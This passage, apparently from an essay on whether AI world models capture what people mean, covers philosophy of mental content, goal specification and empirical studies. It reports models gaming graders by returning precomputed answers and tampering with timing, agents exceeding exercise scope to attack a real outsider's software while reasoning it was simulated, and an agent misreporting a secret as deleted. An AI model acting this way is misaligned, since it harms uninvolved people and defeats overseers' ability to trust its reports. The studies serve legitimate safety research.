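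The reset deleted the email program's setup on Ash's machine, which cut off the agent's access to email but left the message in the online mailbox. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although Ash's owner could still see the email. Shapira and colleagues say that the agent lacked common sense, since it could have suggested changing the password. They compare the failure to the *frame problem*, the old difficulty in AI of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

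This is one case from an exercise designed to find failures, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are. Ash made two errors. It was wrong about where the email was stored, which is an ordinary mistake about the state of the world, and it chose a drastic remedy for a minor problem, although its warning shows that it had some information about how drastic the remedy was.

An agent's explanations can also be a poor guide to what it can do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared language models' explanations with their results on two technical tasks. When the models adjusted how a compiler translates programs, where the causes of a program's speed are largely hidden, their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the settings for training another model, where the relevant measurements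 are visible, their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. The total difference between the tasks is very uncertain, from 33 to 91 points, and two tasks can't establish that visibility caused it. But the results do show that a broad model's ability to make something work can differ from its knowledge of why it works.

### Whether these gaps amount to shallowness

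Models have closed gaps on fixed tests within months, but researchers keep finding new gaps, partly because they look for them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so their benchmark would have contained failures even if models had few weaknesses left. It can show that a particular weakness is shrinking, as the weakness in vision is, but not whether the total number of weaknesses is falling.

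Poor perception is mostly a separate problem from the shallow understanding at issue in the dispute. Someone with bad eyesight may miscount the mugs on a table and still know what a guest wants when they ask for coffee. Similarly, a model that misreads a picture has bad information about one scene but may still know a lot about people's purposes. A better camera or image-processing program might fix the problem without teaching the model anything about people.

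Inconsistency is more relevant because it limits a system's power. Even rare errors add up over a long plan if the system can't correct them. This partly supports premise 3 of the reassuring argument, since a system that often defeats its own plans will struggle to overpower anyone. Ash's reset was this kind of failure, because the plan didn't work by its own standard. But a system that usually judges well can still do serious harm in a rare lapse if the action is irreversible.

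One type of error in Kelly and colleagues' results is much closer to misreading an instruction. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the crucial condition. A shallow world model would produce errors like this, because it works for the usual cases and fails when something important is different.

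Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model grasps implied meaning or the practical intent behind a remark. Such failures may have been hard to find, or the writers may have put more work into other categories. Either way, the benchmark is weak evidence about this ability, which matters most for claim (b), that an accurate model of the world includes what people mean by their instructions.

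The broad models still look very different from Yampolskiy's happiness machine. GPT-6 Astra is better than most physicists at research calculations and also answers most everyday questions correctly, while KataGo mastered Go without learning about anything else. This favours the critics' expectation for systems that learn from a great deal of human writing and that developers train to be useful to the public. It doesn't show that a system trained for a narrower purpose would acquire the same everyday knowledge as it became powerful.

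## What a system must represent for its goal to mean anything

A system trained for one narrow purpose could know very little about what it pursues. Bostrom's well-known *paperclip maximiser* is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would use up the whole world, including people, to do it. Suppose the machine cannot say what paperclips are for, because its model of the world covers steel, wire and bending machines but not offices. One might then doubt that it has a goal about paperclips at all, and wonder whether the danger is real.

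Philosophers use the word *content* for what a belief or desire is about. They disagree about what gives a state its content, so they also disagree about whether this machine wants paperclips.

### A thermostat's desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming it has them. He calls this method the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The method works on people, chess programs and even thermostats. We can predict that a thermostat will switch off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough.

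Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, seems to apply to too many things. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it wanted to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose a desire to fit, so the desire doesn't help us predict anything new. Treating people this way does help us predict a great deal. If a woman on the telephone asks her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Somebody who knew only physics would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

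Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, that a goal must group behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so we need the goal to see what they have in common. A thermostat's goal adds nothing to the explanation, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

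Dennett thinks a thermostat has no concept of heat. If we connected the same device to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank. Its states are about room temperature only because of what we have attached it to. But suppose we add a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, until it could do almost nothing except heat a building. Dennett thinks there is no exact point at which the device begins to represent heat.

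By this standard the paperclip maximiser has a goal, because a single aim explains its mining, smelting and wire-bending. Its ignorance of offices affects which goal it has. Suppose it discovers a cheap alloy that bends into the right shape but snaps when anyone slides paper into it. If the machine switches to the alloy, its goal is better described as making wire of a certain shape than as making things that hold paper together, because only the first goal would have led us to predict the switch.

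### What the frog is snapping at

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes, and this usually gets it a fly. The intentional stance doesn't settle whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small, dark, moving things as long as the two occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that some philosophers look for the answer in the history of the mechanism that makes the frog snap.

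Fred Dretske begins with reliable signs. If a doorbell rings only when a visitor presses the button, its ringing indicates a visitor. Such a sign can't be wrong, because if squirrels start pressing the button, the ringing no longer indicates visitors. Dretske therefore says that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, and that it has this function because evolution or learning recruited it to indicate that thing. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can be mistaken.

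He tested this on sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their usual surroundings leads down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They seem to have made a mistake about where the oxygen-free mud is. But we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly.

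Dretske argued in 1986 that definite content requires learning. Suppose a robot first finds its charger by sight, then learns to find it by its hum, and could learn any number of other cues. Because the robot can keep learning new cues, what it is tracking is the charger rather than any fixed list of cues. On this version of his account, there is no definite answer to whether a frog that can't learn new signs of food is aiming at flies or at small dark things. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature eventually has a fixed list of cues.

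Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the signal. Snapping benefited ancestral frogs only when they caught food, and that benefit explains why the mechanism survived. She concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander replies that the frog's eyes and brain never responded to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected them for responding to it. She thinks the signal means "something small, dark and moving".

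If an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, Millikan and Neander would both expect the frog to snap at it. They disagree only about how to describe the behaviour. Millikan's account implies that the frog makes a mistake, and Neander's implies that it doesn't.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which this difference matters more. The kimu are animals that were all colour-blind until a mutation let some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to look at something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that the kimu's signal therefore means roughly "fewer snorf this way". But if we planted a red flag among a pack of snorf, these kimu would walk eagerly towards it.

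A trained machine could resemble the kimu. Suppose the paperclip maximiser's designers kept only the versions whose clips sold well, and clips sold well because they held paper. On Millikan's account, the machine's goal might then be about usable paperclips, even though it has no information about paper and would readily switch to the brittle alloy. People living near the machine need to know what triggers its behaviour, and the benefit that explains why the designers kept it can be a poor guide to that.

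History also can't be necessary for the behaviour. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to an ordinary human. Many people feel sure that Swampman would have thoughts and desires, but accounts based on history imply that at first he has none, because evolution and learning have given his states no functions. He would still eat, run and fight as that human does. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser that formed by chance would be just as dangerous as one with a history.

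### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no computer program is enough to give a system understanding. His targets were programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger would say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could also give answers of this kind.

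Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he uses a rule book in English to look up which symbols to pass out in response to which shapes. The people outside call the symbols stories, questions and answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet if one of the stories involves a hamburger, he doesn't know it. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

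The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But the system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. The reply hasn't shown that the system does understand, though, so the argument remains unsettled.

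The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a later passage in which Searle restates his conclusion as the claim that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or *intentionality*, the property of being about something. He also thinks we say that a thermostat perceives the temperature only because we extend our own purposes to our tools. If he is right, and the paperclip maximiser is only a computer running a program, then it doesn't want paperclips or anything else.

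In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that we are safer if machines lack consciousness, because the fear that a malicious machine will destroy us requires its malice to be real, and without consciousness it can't be. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replies that Bostrom is worried about a machine that is very good at science and planning and treats people as resources or competition because its plans work better that way, not out of malice. It quotes Stuart Russell, who says the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Bostrom thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligence would.

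Searle's example supports this reply. Suppose the Chinese symbols entering the room are reports from a paperclip factory, and those leaving it are orders to the factory's machines. The man follows the same rules and the factory makes the same paperclips, whether or not anyone in the room knows what a paperclip is. Searle assumed from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so what he calls understanding cannot affect them. He also accepts that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. He denies only that the robots would have a motive, which matters for blame but doesn't change what the robots do.

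The Chinese room doesn't support the argument that a machine without real understanding could never become competent enough to be dangerous, because the thought experiment assumes the competence. Understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's sense, a mental model sensitive to a domain's structure, is much more relevant. The man in the room would find the rule book meaningless whether it was a gigantic list of stored replies like Block's or encoded how restaurants work. But only the second kind would help with a story the book's writers had not foreseen.

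People who want to predict a machine's behaviour can therefore leave Searle's question open. They need to know which features of the world that behaviour tracks, and this depends on how the machine's builders specified its goal. The builders could use a fixed test on its inputs, a reference to something in its world model, or an instruction in words.

### A test applied to inputs

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an acceptable outcome occurs. It has no mind and makes no plans. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads leads to a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if an outcome o has probability P(o) without the Pump and a reset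 probability r(o), its probability with the Pump is

P(o)(1 − r(o)) / Σ P(o′)(1 − r(o′)),

where the sum covers all the possible outcomes.

Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't accept English, but its scanner can match a photograph, so you hold up a picture of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump has a Regret Button, and a future in which you press it is almost certain to be reset, but a burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button.

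Russell explains, in the reply that MIRI quotes, that a system which maximises a function of only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. The test here measures your mother's distance from a point but not her heartbeat. If you forbid explosions, she might still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. We would need to foresee and forbid every terrible way of passing the test, and the wish would grow into a huge table of our judgements. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

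How badly the test fails depends on how strongly it favours extreme distances. A steep rule might keep one in ten of the futures where she lands 100 metres away, one in a billion of those where a firefighter carries her 30 metres, and one in a trillion of those where she falls and lies 15 metres from the centre. A flat rule keeps every future where she is outside.

| What happens to her | Without the Pump | Steep rule | Flat rule |
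|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Falls from a window | 20% | under 0.001% | 67% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 10% | 0.1% | 33% |
| An explosion throws her clear | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.0003% |

The flat rule almost never blows up the building, and if we added "alive and uninjured" it would nearly always bring a firefighter. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore too strong for a familiar emergency and a mild rule. The rule is safe here because most of the likely ways to leave a fire unhurt are harmless. But we would want a very powerful system mainly for outcomes that are unlikely without it, and we know much less about how those would come about.

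In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to people who read the story as a prediction that a superintelligence would not understand human values. The story is about how much information a goal has to contain. The Pump understands nothing, but its test would be just as bad a goal for a machine that understood everything. The galaxy of smiley faces also came from a test of this kind.

De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal defined as a test on inputs keeps its meaning however much an agent revises its picture of the world, because the possible inputs stay the same. But he finds this solution unsatisfactory, because we care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent that could tamper with the signal would have a reason to do so.

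### A pointer into the world model

A builder can instead define the goal by something in the system's world model. A planning robot whose goal is to be in cell 3, rather than to receive a certain sensor reading, gains nothing by covering its sensor. Defining the goal this way creates a new difficulty, because a capable system improves its model and may change the part that the goal refers to.

De Blanc calls the difficulty an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its builders defined by the movements of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Although the new model is better, the goal no longer refers to anything in it.

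His worked example is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's method looks for a translation φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ in the old one. The new utility is then

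U_new(s) = Σ_s′ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′).

To find φ, he also uses a translation in the opposite direction. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree about what the agent would see. A program adjusted both translations to make the total mismatch as small as it could. The table uses the best result from ten runs. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, the second cell from the left.

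| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would expect. For the other goal, it makes the middle cell half as good as cell 2. But if the builders chose cell 2 because there was a socket one step from the left wall, the middle cell is worth nothing. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, even an agent with the original goal might stop one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be correct if the builders wanted the agent three steps from the left wall and assumed that this was the end. The method compares the structures of the two models, and neither model includes the builders' reason for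 choosing the goal.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how people cope, since they go through such crises too. People often cope well. For example, they still wanted warm houses after physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid, and the new theory still included something that did nearly everything they had expected of heat.

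Some concepts have no such successor. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do for somebody who wants ghosts to be happy, if there are no ghosts. Wentworth's general point is that people care mostly about *latent variables*, the things that their world models infer but their senses do not directly show. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent variables. If X stands for all the variables in a person's model and u for the person's utility function, the person can only choose actions that maximise

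E[u(X)],

the expected utility by the person's own beliefs. But people want u(X) itself to be high. They want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy.

Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a remote country. The person marks down the few worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news, because it has learned what makes the person rate a world highly.

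The system might instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But the person often can't foresee the results of those actions, and may lack the concepts to describe them, as a premodern thinker lacked the concept of genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and observing those choices could not reveal this.

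An AI that plans with a person's world model will repeat that person's mistakes about what the AI's actions do. If it plans with its own better model instead, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to find out what these variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means.

Wentworth doesn't think the problem is always hopeless. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern that even an alien would find useful, because studying one tree helps to predict others. Much of what people care about most, such as food, pain and the survival of their children, is probably like this. Ghosts are therefore an extreme case. For ordinary values, a good model will usually contain something suitable for the goal to point to, and the difficulty is making the goal point to that rather than to something similar.

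### An instruction in words

The obvious way to give a system a goal is to tell it what we want. People do this with each other every day, using very short instructions. If we shout to a passer-by to get our mother out of a burning building, we don't have to rule out using an explosion to do it, because the passer-by also wants her to live and so never considers one.

Instructions leave out whatever the speaker takes for granted, and putting a desire into words can require more precision than the desire has. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for some baked beans and hears the reply "Yes sir. How many?", though he had no number in mind. A system that interprets instructions has to supply what is missing and recognise which details don't matter. Both tasks require a model of people, such as the one language models acquire from human writing.

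A system could interpret an instruction perfectly and still not act on it. In the Chinese room, the English rule book has an effect only because Searle understands English and is willing to follow the rules. A machine needs something in its design or training that makes the interpretation guide its actions. Another instruction, such as "do what I mean", can't supply this, because the machine would need something to make it follow that one too. Yudkowsky makes the same point about genies. The wish "do what I should wish for" is safe only if the genie already shares our standards, in which case we don't need to say it.

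The builders therefore have to give the system the goal of following instructions by some means other than another instruction. They can reward it when its results pass a test, for example when a user says "well done", or they can try to make its goal point to a variable in its model, such as what the user meant. Instructions in words let a system take on new tasks without new engineering, but any faults in whatever makes it follow instructions can affect those tasks too.

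### What a better model adds

The builders of the earlier robot, which drives to its charger in cell 3, could train it by approving every run that ends with its battery gauge at "full". Pursuing any of three different goals would have led to approval on every run. The table shows what the robot would later do under each goal if it can plan well and always takes the quickest route to that goal.

| What the goal points to | Charger in cell 3 | Charger moved to cell 1 | Robot can easily rewire the gauge |
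|---|---|---|---|
| Being in cell 3 | drives to cell 3 | drives to cell 3 | drives to cell 3 |
| A charged battery | drives to cell 3 | drives to cell 1 | drives to the charger |
| A gauge that reads "full" | drives to cell 3 | drives to cell 1 | rewires the gauge |

A robot whose model contains only the three cells can have only the first of these goals. Its model has no variable for the battery, so no amount of training on that model could make it pursue a charged battery. A robot whose model also represents the charger, the battery and the gauge can have the goal its owner wants. It can also have either of the other two, and it predicts the results of its actions equally well with any of the three.

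A better model makes the builders' job easier. With the poor model, they would first have to give the robot some way of representing a battery. With the good one, they only have to select a variable that is already there, and a few well-chosen runs may be enough. One run with the charger in cell 1 rules out the goal of being in cell 3. But no run can distinguish a goal about the battery from a goal about the gauge while the builders judge success by the gauge. They have to check the battery in some other way, on a run where the gauge is wrong.

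The robot's own intelligence doesn't replace this work. If its goal is already to have the gauge read "full", a better model of the world may let it describe its builders' mistake exactly, but it still has no reason to make the battery's charge its goal instead, just as the nanny whose goal is brain chemistry has no reason to give up the drip.

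## Knowing what was meant and acting otherwise

A robot whose model includes the charger, the battery and the gauge still needs its goal tied to the battery rather than the gauge. Language models already contain a great deal of information about what people mean and value, so their developers face the similar task of tying the models' goals to that information. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that having this information in the models makes the task easier than MIRI's researchers had forecast.

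### What GPT-4 could already do

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and always expected that it would be hard to make the AI care about them. But he argues that MIRI also expected a separate difficulty in producing a function that people could use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI that understands human values doesn't by itself provide such a function, since it might lie about those values or stay silent.

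He cites several passages as evidence. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Barnett was writing, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett did not expect future models to flood the room, and he concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model like GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and trust its answer about as much as an average person's.

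According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, reply that the forecasts concerned what a system cares about, and that GPT-4's good answers don't show that it cares. Soares said most of the difficulty was in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it matched people in general science.

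The reply is right that answering questions about values is different from acting on them. It is less convincing on the passages about extracting preferences, where Barnett has the better case. But a model that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person might still be a poor guide for a very powerful planner. The planner would search for whatever the model rated highest, including strange outcomes that the model rated wrongly, much as the Outcome Pump with the steep rule finds the explosion.

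Other readers object that MIRI's old arguments have little to do with language models, because MIRI assumed that people would write an AI's goals by hand. Barnett says much the same in a later restatement of his essay. The objection is fair for many of the examples, but MIRI already said in its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, that nobody could write out human intentions in full and that a system would have to learn them from data.

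Barnett's restatement also changes the argument in an important way by stressing that language models usually *carry out* instructions as their users intended. Hundreds of millions of ordinary requests support claim (c), that a system which understands what a person meant will act on it. But those requests don't show how such a system behaves when doing what the user meant conflicts with getting a good result.

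### A coin at the end of the level

Training can give a system a goal its developers didn't intend, even if they made no mistake in the scoring. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. The game generates a new level each time, but during training the coin was always at the far right. The agent got a reward for reaching the coin.

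The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters on levels it had never seen, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards didn't favor learning one over the other. The agent ran past the coin much less often when the researchers also moved it in a small share of the training levels.

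CoinRun shows that skill and aim can generalise separately, but it doesn't test claim (c). Nobody told the agent what its designers wanted, and it had no information about people from which to infer this. A language model has such information, but its training can still leave the same ambiguity, because "do what the user wants" and "do what scores well" earn the same reward wherever the scoring is right.

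### Models that exploit scoring errors

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a very fast program for a calculation. o3's program found the answer the grader had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the grader's timing.

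METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the gap was that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user intended, it answered no every time.

Newer models still do this. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares successive models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The share of tasks with at least one reward hack rose from 1.28 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 12.82 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1.49 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 4.48 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These percentages fit one and ten tasks out of 78 for the GPT models, and one and three out of 67 for the Claude models, so the Claude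 increase could easily be chance. The rates also depend on how many faults the tasks contain.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks and concluded that Anthropic's recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users had reported in earlier ones. It also found that more models tried to cheat on tasks at the limit of their abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, warns against inferring from these comparisons that larger models cheat more, because the models also differ in training and in their opportunities to inspect the tests.

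These counts don't measure what the models understood. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) does, by asking small models about gaps between the scoring and the real task. Models began to exploit the gaps only once they could describe them. Further training to follow instructions improved their understanding of the gaps, with one model's score for this rising from 0.65 to 0.82, while safety training partly kept them from using what they knew. Better understanding of how the score differs from the task therefore lets a model either cheat or avoid cheating, and something else determines which it does.

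### A target that the model called real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more serious mismatch between answers and actions. In July 2026, it was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests gave models access to the open internet, with some safety filters turned off. In one run, Mythos 5 attacked a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

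Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had sincerely believed this on good grounds, the incident would have resulted from a factual mistake and would be weak evidence about claim (c). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the full report of AISI's study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access.

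During long tasks, the model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a decisive step in the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real outsider, that the exercise did not authorise the attack, and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

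With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. The facts about the maintainer changed the model's answers to the researchers without changing its actions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in three of 25 runs.

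Other models had a similar mismatch. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, attacked at least once while saying, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model carried an attack on an outsider through to the last stage, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

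| Model | Attacks that reached the last stage | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
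| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less than it did, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their conduct, which could explain why they attacked less. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs.

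The rates also vary with the test. In Anthropic's simulation of a different incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The models rank in the same order as in AISI's scenarios, but 30 per cent is still substantial.

### Knowledge that is not in use

A critic could accept all these results and still defend claim (c). Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift gives a patient a drug the patient is allergic to. If someone had asked about the allergy a minute earlier, the nurse would have answered correctly. The nurse cares about the patient but didn't remember the allergy when it mattered. A smuggler who knowingly breaks customs law can also answer questions about it correctly, so a quiz would not distinguish the smuggler from the nurse.

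If Mythos 5 is like the nurse, its fault is a failure of understanding after all. It has *stated* knowledge, which it can produce when asked, but not *applied* knowledge, which guides what it does. Claim (c) could then be true of everything the model properly grasps while acting. If the model is like the smuggler, claim (c) is false.

The critic can point to AISI's replays, where the reasoning of models that attacked mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In many runs, then, the model never considered that its attack would harm real people, though it would have said so if asked.

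In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments on another incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during an exercise after a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

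Anthropic also replayed the run with a reminder that only the named systems were within the exercise. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays. That fell to 55 per cent when it had taken one step after the reminder, and to 40 per cent after three steps. Without a reminder it never stopped. This looks more like the model ceasing to take the limit into account as it worked than like indifference to it, although a model that simply obeyed its latest message would behave the same way.

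But the model's errors all favored one conclusion, whereas a tired nurse would sometimes also withhold a safe drug. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 treated the date as a sign of simulation because it was 2026, the year Anthropic released the model. It also reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only one left, which assumes that the situation was an exercise. It gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

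Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If so, the model does fail to understand, but partly because of its aim. The critic then can't use this failure to defend claim (c), because better knowledge would not correct a belief that the model forms to suit its aim.

Either reading counts against the reassuring argument, because a capable model attacked an outsider even though it could have said, if asked, that this was wrong. The difference between the readings matters more to developers, because a model that fails to apply its knowledge may need only better reminders and memory, while one that recognizes an action is wrong and takes it anyway needs different training.

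### Experiments that could tell them apart

A simple model of the choice helps to show what to test. Let p be the probability that the system gives, at the moment it acts, to its target being real. Let B be how much it values finishing the task, and H how much it objects to harming a real person. It goes ahead if

B > pH, or equivalently p < B/H.

A system like the nurse has a high H but a mistakenly low p, while a system like the smuggler has a low H. If H is 100 times B, the system should stop once it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the target is real. If H is only 1.5 times B, it will continue until that chance passes 67 per cent.

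One experiment is therefore to raise p, check that the higher figure appears in the system's reasoning, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did something close to this with replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. With stronger evidence, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Forgetting can't explain this result, because the model mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real.

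When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore seems to object to harming real people, but too weakly to stop unless it is nearly certain that the system is real. The result for an internal Anthropic research model was more favourable to the critic. That model stopped attacking in 5.5 per cent of replays from one point, but in all of them when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

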